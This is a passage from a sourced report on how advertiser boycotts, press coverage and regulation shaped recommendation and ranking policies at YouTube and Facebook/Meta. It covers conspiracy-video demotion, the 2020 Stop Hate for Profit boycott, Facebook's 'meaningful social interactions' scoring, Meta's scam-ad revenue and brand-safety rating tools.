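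The study has no data from before October 2018, so it can't show whether recommendations improved after the 2017 boycott. It also began shortly before the peak in conspiracy recommendations, so if late 2018 was an unusual boom in conspiracy videos, some of the later fall might have happened without any change of policy. But a fading boom would not easily explain why ten leading channels almost disappeared from the recommendations while others were recommended more. The pattern of topics also suggests deliberate action. The researchers found few recommended videos on the three topics that YouTube had named, while videos about QAnon and aliens building the pyramids still appeared. In early 2020 they found no recommended conspiracy videos about the coronavirus, although YouTube hosted many. They concluded that YouTube was technically able to demote such material and that its policy determined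 what it demoted.

The software browsed without an account or a viewing history, so it received no personalised recommendations. Someone who often watched conspiracy videos would probably have been offered more of them, and the study can't show whether that person's recommendations improved at the same rate. The study also missed videos with comments turned off. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand warn in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* that valid results in studies of this kind depend on many decisions about method, each with its own drawbacks.

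### Real viewers and other sites

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of artificial users by combining survey answers with records of what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020. Most of the viewing of extremist channels and the milder "alternative" ones came from a small group of people who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These people often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe to the channels rarely saw them recommended.

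That fits YouTube's claim that its recommender no longer introduces many people to such material. But it doesn't show that the 2019 change was responsible, because the researchers had no matching records from 2018. The policy also let YouTube keep recommending borderline videos to subscribers, the people most likely to watch them. Tech Policy Press' *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix Its Extremism Problem* points out that YouTube was still a major host of QAnon videos in 2020 and removed many QAnon channels only later that year.

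Demotion might also affect how often people share videos elsewhere. Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, examined links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit over the eight months around the announcement. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier pattern forward and compares it with what happened. Their model was:

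ln(v<sub>g,t</sub> + 1) = β₁ ln(v<sub>t</sub> + 1) + β₂ ln(v<sub>g,t−1</sub> + 1) + β₃T + β₄d

Here v<sub>g,t</sub> is the number of videos from group g that people shared on day t, and v<sub>t</sub> is the number of all YouTube videos they shared that day. T is 0 before the announcement and 1 after it, and d is the number of days since. A jump would appear in β₃ and a gradual change in β₄.

Sharing of the conspiracy videos that Faddoul and colleagues had identified fell on both sites, by about 0.7% a day. Sharing of videos from a network of politically extreme channels fell by about 0.3% a day. Sharing of mainstream news videos rose, so people had not simply lost interest in YouTube links.

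The researchers also looked at all videos from channels that specialised in conspiracy theories, including the less blatant ones. After the announcement, sharing of these videos rose by about 16% on Reddit and did not change significantly on Twitter. Creators may have moved towards material that the classifier was less likely to catch, or fans may have shared the videos more because YouTube was recommending them less. Other events in the same months could have affected all these trends, and the researchers counted links rather than views.

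### What happened inside the company

The fullest account of YouTube's internal debates is *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2019 that the Daily Herald reprinted. Bloomberg's reporters spoke to more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. Most were anonymous, some had grievances, and YouTube disputed the claim that it put engagement first.

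One named source, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger, proposed before leaving Google in 2016 that videos "close to the line" of the removal policy should stay on the site but not be recommended. YouTube's head of policy turned the proposal down. It was almost the same as the policy that YouTube announced in January 2019. YouTube therefore had the idea before the boycott but became willing to act on it only afterwards.

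The boycott did not quickly change that willingness. In October 2017 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, presented Google's leaders with a plan that staff called Project Bean. YouTube would pool its income and pay creators according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, even if the videos carried no ads. One aim was to help the makers of sex-education and music videos that large advertisers found too risqué. But the plan would also have rewarded anyone who could hold an audience through outrage. One person who worked on it thought Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist who founded Infowars, would have become one of YouTube's best-paid creators.

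Engineers had spent at least a year on the plan, so it probably began before the boycott. It also dealt with creators' pay rather than video ranking. Even so, seven months after advertisers left, YouTube's management wanted to tie creators' incomes more closely to engagement and less to advertisers' choices. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan. Two people told Bloomberg that he feared it would worsen "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly what they already believe. Another attributed the rejection to the complexity of the payments.

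In February 2018 a video claiming that survivors of a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, were actors reached YouTube's trending page. Policy staff soon suggested limiting that page to vetted news sources, but management refused. At the time YouTube was trying to get people to watch more news videos. That July, however, it began featuring established news organisations more prominently.

### Who caused the change

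No large boycott was under way when YouTube finally adopted something like Zunger's proposal. Procter & Gamble and AT&T, two of the best-known companies to leave in 2017, had already returned, though AT&T had done so only earlier that month. The new policy did not separate ads from bad videos, and the announcement presented it as a benefit to viewers without mentioning advertisers.

The press and politicians were more active at the time. According to Kelleher's *Up Next* (2019), YouTube made its announcement one day after a BuzzFeed feature on how its recommendations led people towards extreme videos. YouTube couldn't have built such a system in a day, so the article can at most have affected the timing of the announcement. But the feature followed a long run of similar stories, and YouTube's examples of borderline content were typical subjects of that coverage. In February, after a measles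 outbreak and many reports about vaccine conspiracy theories, YouTube added some anti-vaccination videos to the new borderline category. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate technology companies were complaining about the same videos. Faddoul and colleagues attribute the policy to pressure from legislators and the public.

Press stories did not always bring results. Mozilla's *Congratulations, YouTube. Now Show Your Work* describes a pattern in which YouTube answered each new report by criticising the researchers' methods and making vague promises to improve.

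Staff proposed the change and kept raising the problem, but managers overruled them for years. Five senior employees who left in the two years before the investigation privately said they did so because YouTube had failed to control disturbing videos. User surveys could have supported the change, since YouTube reports that most viewers do not want recommendations of borderline videos. But surveys alone would not have produced it, because people who seek out such videos often rate them highly.

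Advertisers may have influenced the change indirectly. Once many of them refused to appear on borderline videos, YouTube earned little when people watched those videos, so it stood to lose less revenue by demoting them than when Zunger made the proposal. No insider is on record as giving this reason, but it fits the incentives that Goodrow later described. Most likely, press coverage and the threat of regulation prompted the 2019 change, and advertisers had already reduced the revenue YouTube would lose by making it.

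### "Responsible growth" and what YouTube optimises now

The demotion policy did not specify what the rest of the ranking should maximise, and engineers do not decide this themselves. At a conference in March 2017, Paul Covington, who had helped to design the system, was asked how the team chose its targets. He called it "kind of a product decision" in which another division chose the metric and the engineers increased it.

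In February 2019 Google published a white paper, *How Google Fights Disinformation*, which describes YouTube's company-wide goal as "Responsible Growth" and no longer just "Growth". Bloomberg called this a new core metric in the summary of its investigation, but noted that YouTube had not publicly explained what the metric measured. A company can adopt such a goal without changing what its algorithm maximises.

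YouTube's spokeswoman told Bloomberg that in late 2016 the company added a measure of "social responsibility" to the recommender, based partly on shares, likes and dislikes. Since 2017, she said, it had also used a metric called "responsibility", which included answers to satisfaction surveys. The 2016 measure came before the boycott, so advertisers' departure cannot have started the move away from pure watch time. All the inputs that YouTube named measure whether viewers approved of a video, not whether it harmed anyone else.

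YouTube now describes an objective with no fixed formula. Todd Beaupré, who works on its recommendations, said each signal's importance varies between people and even for the same person at different times, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. Time spent may matter more on a television, while a like or dislike may be more informative on a phone, where it is easier to tap. Beaupré told Digiday that separate teams handle recommendations for short videos and live streams, and that a dislike counts as evidence of a bad experience, not as engagement. These accounts concern the viewer's satisfaction, while the demotion of borderline content is a separate rule. In 2021, YouTube's goal for that rule was to keep recommended views of borderline content below 0.5% of all views.

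### February 2019: advertisers leave over comments on children's videos

Three weeks after the January announcement, advertisers did boycott YouTube. On 17 February the video blogger Matt Watson posted a 20-minute video about predatory comments on ordinary videos of young girls, such as clips of gymnastics. Commenters pointed one another to particular moments in the videos. Watson also showed that once a user clicked on one of these videos, YouTube recommended more like it.

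Within three days, Nestlé's American companies, Epic Games and Dr. Oetker had paused their advertising, and Disney had reportedly done the same (Bergen, De Vynck and Palmeri, 2019, *Disney, Epic Games Pull YouTube Ads After Blogger Makes 'Pedophilia Ring' Claim*). YouTube said that less than $8,000 of advertising had run on the videos in the previous 60 days, and promised refunds. The companies were clearly not reacting to the amount they had spent there. AT&T, Hasbro and Kellogg also left (Casey, *When Boycotts Work*). AT&T said it would stay away "until Google can protect our brand from offensive content of any kind".

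YouTube quickly restricted comments. By 21 February it had disabled them on tens of millions of videos and deleted offending accounts, according to ABC7 News' *Nestle, AT&T pull YouTube ads over pedophile comments* (2019). A week later it announced that it would turn off comments on videos showing minors, as Newcomb reported in *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments* (2019). The work would take several months, and a small number of channels could keep their comments, according to DW's *YouTube blocks comments on videos with kids*. The change took away a tool that creators use to build an audience, but it did more than protect brands because it also removed a way for predators to find one another.

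The other half of Watson's complaint was about recommendations, and YouTube did much less about those. Casey credited the company with disabling the algorithms that led users to the videos, but events in June make that hard to believe. While studying YouTube in Brazil, Jonas Kaiser, Yaso Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that the recommender was still gathering videos of children and offering them to people who had watched similar ones. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *On YouTube's Digital Playground* (2019), their discovery prompted a policy change.

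The New York Times' *On YouTube’s Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles* describes a ten-year-old girl near Rio de Janeiro whose innocent video of herself and a friend in a backyard pool drew 400,000 views. Much of that audience came from recommendations, according to MIT Technology Review's *YouTube’s algorithms make it easier for pedophiles to find more videos* (2019). A system that maximises predicted viewing can produce this result without any information about why people are watching.

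In *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019), published on 3 June, YouTube said it had extended its limits on recommending borderline content to videos of minors in risky situations, and had already applied them to tens of millions of videos. It listed this among the changes of "the past several months", so some of the work may have begun before the newspaper's report, perhaps in response to the February withdrawal. YouTube later said it had kept such videos out of recommendations since 2016, but if so, the earlier system had missed a great many.

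The researchers' findings suggested the simpler remedy of not recommending videos of children at all. YouTube first told the newspaper's reporter, Max Fisher, that it was moving toward this, according to Lifehacker. It then said that recommendations would stay on because creators relied on them for traffic.

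## Facebook: the 2020 boycott and Meta's looser rules since 2025

The companies that left YouTube in 2017 and 2019 mostly objected to the content their own ads had run beside. The civil rights groups that organised the 2020 boycott of Facebook had a wider aim. They wanted to use advertisers' money to change how Facebook treated hateful content in general, including what it recommended. Outsiders also know more than usual about what Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) was optimising at the time, because internal documents later became public.

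### Stop Hate for Profit

On 17 June 2020, about three weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, the coalition Stop Hate for Profit asked businesses to stop advertising on Facebook and Instagram throughout July. Its members included the Anti-Defamation League (which campaigns against antisemitism), the NAACP, Color of Change, the National Hispanic Media Coalition and Sleeping Giants, an activist group that presses advertisers to leave far-right sites. According to *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025), one grievance was that Facebook treated inflammatory statements by President Trump differently than other platforms did.

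The coalition made ten demands, which Stop Hate for Profit's *Facebook Product Recommendations* sets out in full. In shortened form, it wanted Facebook to:

1. appoint a senior civil rights executive to check products and policies for discrimination, bias and hate
2. submit to regular independent audits of hate and misinformation
3. refund advertisers whose ads ran next to content that it later removed for breaking its rules
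4. remove groups focused on white supremacy, militias, antisemitism, violent conspiracies, vaccine misinformation or climate denial
5. adopt "common-sense changes" to its policies to reduce radicalisation and hate
6. stop recommending or amplifying groups associated with hate, misinformation or conspiracies, and content from those groups (**recommendations and ranking**)
7. automatically flag hateful content in private groups for human review
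8. end its exemption for politicians, remove misinformation about voting and prohibit politicians' calls to violence
9. create expert teams to review reports of identity-based hate
10. let people who face severe harassment speak to an employee

Only the sixth demand directly concerned recommendations or ranking, and it was for demotion, the fourth of the five levels of change. Facebook could have met it in full and still ranked everything else as before. The first demand might have led further, since the new executive was supposed to consider the potential for radicalisation in the platform's design. The organisers did not ask Facebook to maximise something else in any of their ten demands. Only the third demand concerned adjacency, the main complaint against YouTube in 2017.

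At its height the boycott included about 1,100 advertisers. Hill interviewed three participating companies and found that their motives went beyond brand safety. Employees pressed many firms to show they took the moment seriously, especially firms that had responded late to the protests in May. The owner of a small agency called the campaign "something doable".

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met the organisers on 7 July. They said he made it clear that he did not intend to act on any of their requests.

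### Why revenue barely moved

Facebook's largest advertisers supplied a small part of its income. The 100 highest-spending brands accounted for $4.2 billion of its ad revenue in 2019, or about 6%, according to an estimate by the advertising-data firm Pathmatics that Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* quotes from CNN. Facebook's finance chief gave a higher figure in July 2020, telling analysts that the top 100 advertisers had supplied 16% of ad revenue in the second quarter (Rev, *Facebook FB Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2020). The figures may differ because one advertiser can own many brands and because Pathmatics estimates spending from outside the company. On either figure, more than four-fifths of ad revenue came from smaller advertisers, of which Facebook had over 9 million.

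Many of the largest advertisers also stayed. Fortune (2020) reported that Home Depot, AT&T and HBO were among the top spenders in July. Early in the boycott, WARC, a marketing research company, calculated that the brands then in it had spent nearly $300 million on Facebook in the United States the year before, or 0.92% of Facebook's American ad revenue. A month's worth would be about $25 million. Hill cites a much larger figure, about $7 billion, for the value to Facebook of 200 major corporations in the boycott. That figure is hard to reconcile with Pathmatics' $4.2 billion for the top 100 brands, which includes brands that didn't join.

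As with YouTube in 2017, the public list of boycotters did not reliably show which companies had cut their ad spending. Some Unilever brands that had joined still bought a few ads in July. Geico and Walmart, which had not publicly joined, cut their spending by around $90,000 a day each. Taking all this together, an analyst quoted by Fortune expected Facebook to lose $200 million in July.

Facebook's results suggest that a loss of that size is plausible but hardly mattered. On 30 July, Facebook (2020) reported that ad revenue in the first three weeks of the month had grown by about 10% from a year earlier, the same rate as in the second quarter. But the second-quarter average included several weeks in April with no growth, so growth in May and June must have been faster than 10%, and it probably slowed in July. A loss of $200 million would have taken about three percentage points off July's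 growth. Facebook named the boycott as one of four influences on its outlook, along with the economy, falling use as lockdowns ended, and limits on ad targeting.

The slowdown did not last. Facebook (2020) announced in October that third-quarter revenue had risen 22% to $21.5 billion. If growth was 10% throughout July, it must have averaged about 28% in August and September, and returning boycotters could account for at most a fifth of that acceleration. Facebook attributed the demand to the pandemic, which had moved much shopping online.

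Facebook's auctions also reduced the loss from the boycott. Suppose a coffee chain would have paid $10 to show its ad to a thousand people, and the next-highest bidder offers $9. If the chain leaves, Facebook loses only $1, because the other bidder takes the space. Facebook would lose the full $10 only if nobody else wanted to reach those people, which is unusual on a platform with 9 million advertisers.

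Most companies resumed spending after July, as Zuckerberg had reportedly told employees they would. But Abril (2020), in *The Facebook ad boycott ended months ago*, found that Verizon, Clorox, Coca-Cola, HP and Lego were still refusing to advertise on Facebook in November, although Lego was buying ads on Instagram. Microsoft, Facebook's third-largest advertiser in 2019, cut its spending from an average of $5.1 million a month in the second quarter of 2020 to almost nothing in the third.

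MediaPost, citing Pathmatics data, reported that 17 of the 25 largest advertisers that joined the boycott spent less on Facebook in the year after it than in the year before, though some may have been saving money during the pandemic. Sensor Tower's *Did the Facebook Boycotts Change Digital Spending* reports that total ad spending on Facebook still rose by more than $2 billion in that year. If all the boycotters had returned in August, one could argue that a longer boycott would have worked. Facebook's growth during a year when many large advertisers spent less weakens that argument.

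### What Facebook conceded

Facebook nevertheless changed a good many policies in the months after June 2020. The table places the main ones on the five-level scale.

| Concession | Date | Level of change | Under way before the boycott? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the civil rights audit | July 2020 | None (a review) | Yes, since 2018 |
| Senior civil rights executive | July 2020 | None (staffing) | Partly: the auditors also wanted more expertise in-house |
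| Outside audit of brand-safety controls | July 2020 | 1 (ad placement), and only to check it | Unclear |
| Ban on calls for harassment | Summer 2020 | 3 (removal) | Unclear |
| Measures against QAnon | August to October 2020 | 2 (demonetisation), 3 and 4 (demotion) | Unclear |
| Shared definitions of harmful content | September 2020 | 1 | Yes, since 2019 |
| Ban on Holocaust denial | October 2020 | 3 | Partly: Facebook had spent a year consulting on a related rule |

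The civil rights audit is the clearest example of something the boycott did not cause. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, recounts in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* that she accepted Facebook's invitation in May 2018. She had published two updates before the final report came out in July 2020. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote in *Making Progress on Civil Rights* (2020) that the auditors had done most of the work long before the boycott. The timing still gave the report a much larger audience and may have made its recommendations harder to ignore.

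Some of those recommendations concerned the algorithm. According to Fortune (2020), the auditors worried that Facebook's ranking might inadvertently fuel extreme and polarising content, and wanted its teams to follow best practice when building algorithms. By November 2021 the company had carried out 65 of the report's 117 actions and recommendations, according to Meta (2021). Another 42 were in progress or ongoing, eight were under evaluation, and the company had rejected two. These figures don't show whether any of the 65 changed what the ranking rewarded.

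The shared definitions were also in preparation before the boycott. In September 2020 Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed with advertisers, through GARM, on common categories of harmful content. The agreement followed 15 months of talks, according to PANA's *WFA and platforms make major progress to address harmful content* (2020), so the talks began about a year before the boycott. Reuters' *Advertisers agree deal with social media on steps to curb harmful content* (Geller, 2020) presented the deal as coming after the boycotts, which is true but could mislead. The boycott may have sped up the talks. In July, Facebook's head of marketing was already telling advertisers about the planned definitions, according to Axios' *Advertising giants agree to evaluate mutual definition of hate speech* (2020).

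There is a stronger case that the boycott led to the Holocaust-denial ban. The Anti-Defamation League was one of the organisers, and a version of the demands published by the NAACP included removing Holocaust-denial groups. In 2018, Zuckerberg had defended leaving Holocaust-denial posts online. But Holocaust survivors were running a separate campaign that summer, posting one video a day addressed to him. PBS's *Facebook bans Holocaust denial, distortion posts* reported that the 75th video appeared the day before Facebook announced the ban. The presidential election was also three weeks away. In *Removing Holocaust Denial Content*, Bickert (2020), who ran Facebook's content policy, cited rising antisemitism and young people's ignorance of the Holocaust, and did not mention advertisers. Zuckerberg wrote that data on antisemitic violence had changed his mind. Because these pressures coincided,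 nobody outside the company can say how much the boycott contributed.

Of Facebook's measures, those against the QAnon conspiracy movement changed the recommender most. Facebook's *An Update to How We Address Movements and Organizations Tied to Violence* (2020) describes these measures. On 19 August 2020, Facebook began removing QAnon groups and pages that discussed potential violence. It stopped recommending the rest, barred their pages from advertising and selling products, and promised to rank their posts lower. From 16 September, it ranked those posts lower even in the feeds of people who had joined the groups. On 6 October, it banned all pages, groups and Instagram accounts representing QAnon, whether or not they mentioned violence. By 12 January 2021, it had removed about 10,500 QAnon groups and 27,300 Instagram accounts.

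Facebook therefore did what the sixth demand asked, but only for this one movement. It said it acted because of violence and other offline harm. For example, it said false claims about who had started wildfires on the west coast had distracted officials from fighting the fires. Concern about violence is enough to explain the decision without the boycott, though Facebook would have had little reason to credit its critics even if they had influenced it.

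Facebook kept a related promise less well. In January 2021, days after rioters attacked the US Capitol, it repeated that it was not recommending civic groups to users. The Markup's *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) tested this with a panel of more than 1,900 Facebook users who shared data on what the site showed them. In December 2020, 12 of the 100 groups that Facebook recommended most often to the panel were political. A platform can easily announce a demotion, but advertisers will struggle to check it if they cannot see it.

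Company leaders denied that the boycott had influenced them. Sandberg told investors that Facebook was working on hate speech out of principle and "not because of pressure from advertisers". Zuckerberg had said that the company would not change its policies because of a threat to a small percentage of its revenue. These denials are weak evidence, because admitting that a boycott worked would invite another. The organisers claimed success when July ended, citing the civil rights executive and the removal of extremist groups among other things, but a year later they called Facebook's progress on their demands "minimal at best".

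### The boycott compared with GARM

Hill uses more than 100 documents and eight interviews to compare the boycott with GARM as different ways of using advertisers' influence. In the boycott, activists recruited companies, which pressed publicly for a social aim for a month. In GARM, advertisers, agencies and platforms negotiated standards over several years. GARM's members wanted ads to run in suitable places and wanted independent proof that the ads they paid for had reached real people.

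Hill finds that Facebook used its work with GARM to deflect pressure from the Stop Hate for Profit boycott. When the campaign demanded changes to its content rules, Facebook told advertisers about that work and listed it in its point-by-point public reply. Facebook could then say that it met the advertising industry's standard of responsibility without accepting the activists' demands. GARM's governing documents did not include opposition to racism, the boycott's purpose, as a value.

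This suggests that industry standards can weaken a boycott as well as continue its work. An advertiser that wanted to return to Facebook in August could justify this to its staff by pointing to the agreement being prepared. Hill also argues that GARM rewarded platforms for removing too much, because it judged them partly on how little harmful material appeared near ads. Platforms had no similar incentive to avoid removing sexual health information by mistake.

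Hill concludes that the boycott added to public criticism that motivated changes at Facebook, even if the money involved was mostly symbolic. The interviews took place between January and August 2020, before most of the concessions, so they are better evidence of why companies joined than of what the boycott achieved. Hill also notes that neither GARM nor the boycott's organisers looked to governments for a solution.

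### "Meaningful social interactions"

None of the concessions changed Facebook's optimisation objective. That objective dated from January 2018, when Zuckerberg changed product teams' goal from finding relevant content for users to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. Adam Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed, wrote that Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher (Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*). This would move posts from friends and family up the feed and move videos and articles from publishers down.

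This was a change at the fifth level, and no advertiser boycott preceded it. Facebook said it made the change because research on well-being suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to one another. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

The company had another reason, which became public in September 2021 when the Wall Street Journal published a series based on internal documents. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

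Facebook measured success with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook arranged the feed to produce as many of these interactions as possible.

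The weakness is that people also comment on posts that make them angry, and the formula has no term for whether they enjoyed the post. Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 100 likes and 3 comments, while a post insulting supporters of a political party gets 20 likes and 20 comments. If every comment counts as significant and we ignore the multipliers, the photo earns 100 + 3 × 30 = 190 points and the insult earns 20 + 20 × 30 = 620.

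Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in the autumn of 2018. One BuzzFeed list, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. On the points scale, those comments could have counted as much as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of that year, so it had its own reasons to dislike the new ranking.

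Facebook's own researchers, who had less to gain, reached similar conclusions. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the new system favoured. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Political parties in several countries told Facebook they had changed what they posted. One party's social media team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the algorithm.

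These documents are good evidence that publishers and parties believed the ranking rewarded anger and adapted to it. They are weaker evidence of how much angrier Facebook became, because the Journal described no test comparing the old algorithm with the new one. The Polish estimate is a party's account of its own conduct, and the party may prefer to blame an algorithm. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but the researchers' complaint was that the ranking made matters worse. The company also pointed to new tests that reduced political content, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

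The change did have benefits. Posts from close friends were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook had replaced a measure of attention with one that seemed closer to what people valued, but the new measure was also misaligned.

### Did the boycott alter it?

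In the spring of 2020, before the boycott began, Facebook weakened one component of its ranking for civic and health information. The component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's position if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Tests had shown that weakening it for these topics reduced the spread of false content.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not want to apply it broadly. The company would accept a safer ranking only if it did not materially reduce meaningful social interactions (MSI), the measure it was maximising. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," Stepanov wrote.

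The boycott came three months later and does not seem to have changed this. On the earnings call at the end of July, Zuckerberg told investors that enabling more meaningful social interactions "is how we succeed". The next relevant step that Hagey and Horwitz report came in August 2021, a year after the boycott, when Facebook expanded tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. This followed the attack on the Capitol, criticism of Facebook's part in it, and surveys in which users asked for less politics. The change left the objective in place for everything except political content.

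Facebook may have made other adjustments that the documents did not reveal, but the known sequence of events doesn't suggest that the boycott changed the system's objective. Staff had proposed a specific change to how the system scored posts, and management had rejected a broad version of it out of concern for engagement. More than a thousand advertisers then joined the boycott without asking for that change. They had little way of knowing to ask, because the points system was secret until the following year. They complained instead about hateful groups and Trump's posts, which they could see.

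### Looser rules and rising revenue

In January 2025 Meta reversed much of its earlier tightening. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the plan in a post called *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*. Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write notes on misleading posts instead. It would focus its automated filters on illegal material and serious violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. It also narrowed its ban on hateful conduct to allow users, for example, to call gay and transgender people mentally ill, though it kept its ban on Holocaust denial.

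Two of the changes directly affected ranking. Kaplan wrote that Meta had been demoting too many posts only because its systems predicted they might break the rules, and that it was ending most of these demotions. Meta would also bring back political content, which it had been reducing since 2021, for people whose behaviour suggested they wanted it. A company can withdraw level-four measures as easily as it introduced them.

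No comparable boycott followed, although large advertisers had objected to much milder policies in 2020. Hill, writing that March, expected the more permissive definitions of hateful conduct at Meta and X to test both kinds of advertiser pressure severely. Advertisers were less able to act together, since GARM had closed in 2024 after X sued it, and advertising agencies would soon face antitrust action over joint boycotts. Donald Trump was also about to return to office, so a company that publicly left Meta over its speech rules risked a quarrel with the new administration.

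Meta assured advertisers that its brand-safety tools would stay. Advertisers that can keep their ads away from abusive posts have less reason to care whether Meta still shows those posts to users. At the end of January, Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told analysts that the company had seen no noticeable effect on advertisers' spending. Revenue grew by 16% in the first quarter of 2025 and by 26% in the third, and it was still rising quickly in 2026. Any advertisers who disliked the new rules did not withhold enough money to stop Meta from growing quickly. The growth does not show that advertisers liked the rules, however, because Meta had also improved its ad targeting in those years.

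### When the paying customers do the harm

Some advertisers are themselves a problem, rather than a possible check on the platform. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz, one of the two reporters on the 2021 article, published a Reuters investigation based on another set of internal documents, *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. In late 2024 Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That is about 80 times what the analyst expected Facebook to lose to the boycott in July 2020.

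According to one document, Meta's users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. They promoted fake shops, fraudulent investments, illegal casinos and banned medical products. Meta's systems flagged many of the advertisers as suspicious, but the company banned them only if the systems predicted at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more for their ads, as a deterrent. The higher price may have deterred some of them, but Meta earned more from each one who paid it.

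The ad system chooses ads based on each user's past behaviour, so the people most at risk, those who had already clicked on a scam ad, were likely to see more of them. YouTube's recommender had the same fault when it gathered videos of children for a particular audience.

Horwitz also found that in the first half of 2025, Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, about $135 million out of $90 billion. Meta said the figure came from a budget forecast and was not a hard limit. It called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because the estimate counted many legitimate ads, and said user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half in 18 months. Even half the estimated share would have come to $8 billion a year.

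Honest advertisers have some reason to object to scam ads. Scammers bid against them and push up prices, and users who have lost money to one ad may distrust the next. But this harm is spread thinly over millions of businesses, and a scam ad shown to one user doesn't embarrass a company whose ad was shown to another. No boycott on the scale of 2020 has formed over scam ads. Users lose the most, but they don't pay Meta, so they can't put pressure on it by withholding money.

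The remaining source of pressure is government. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission took up fake ads in a rulemaking, the procedure by which an American agency writes binding regulations. How much such a rule changes Meta's behaviour will depend on whether it makes the platform liable as well as the scammer, and on the size of the penalties. The size matters because, according to the documents Horwitz obtained, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with higher legal risk alone.

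## The brand-safety industry and what its tools measure

When Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, it assured advertisers that they could still use tools that keep their ads away from particular kinds of posts. An industry builds such tools for social media and the rest of the web. Boycotts are rare, but this software runs every day, so what it measures largely determines what advertisers' routine pressure can correct.

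### From a web page to a withheld bid

Suppose an airline doesn't want its ads to run on articles about plane crashes. Nobody can check each page during an auction that lasts milliseconds, so brand-safety companies rate pages in advance. The process, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining brand safety*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A brand-safety company's software visits pages, apps and videos. It assigns each one to categories such as violence or alcohol, usually with a level of risk, and stores the result.
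2. A reader opens an article. The publisher's system invites bids for the ad space and includes the article's web address in the invitation.
3. The airline's bidding software, which the trade calls a demand-side platform, looks up the address in its copy of the ratings.
4. If the rating breaks the airline's rules, the software doesn't bid. The auction goes ahead, and another company's ad appears.
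5. If the airline bids and wins, code from the brand-safety company loads with the ad and checks the page. Depending on the airline's settings, the code either blocks the ad at the last moment or lets it run and reports the problem.

The common technical standard for these ad auctions has no field for a safety rating. The rating stays inside the bidder's software, and a publisher may notice only that fewer companies are bidding.

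Pages without a rating can also lose bids. According to Google's *About Integral Ad Science's media quality verification*, Google's buying tool does not bid on a page if Integral Ad Science (IAS), one of the main rating companies, has no information about it. Rijo describes this as an option for advertisers. IAS usually takes up to 24 hours to classify a new site. If new articles on existing sites wait that long, a breaking story could lose bids during the hours when most people read it.

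IAS cannot filter YouTube videos before an advertiser bids in Google's tool. It can only measure afterwards where the ads ran, so filtering in advance depends on YouTube's own classifiers and suitability tiers. Griffin reports that Meta and TikTok built their filters with Zefr, a company that combines machine learning with some human review.

### Keywords, classifiers and GARM's "floor"

Early filters mostly searched for words. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (Smith, Grossman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an advertiser that blocks "breast" and avoids some pornography but also articles about breast cancer research. The word "shoot" is just as likely to come from a football report as from a crime story. Newer classifiers use machine learning to take the surrounding text into account, and all the main companies now advertise their use of AI.

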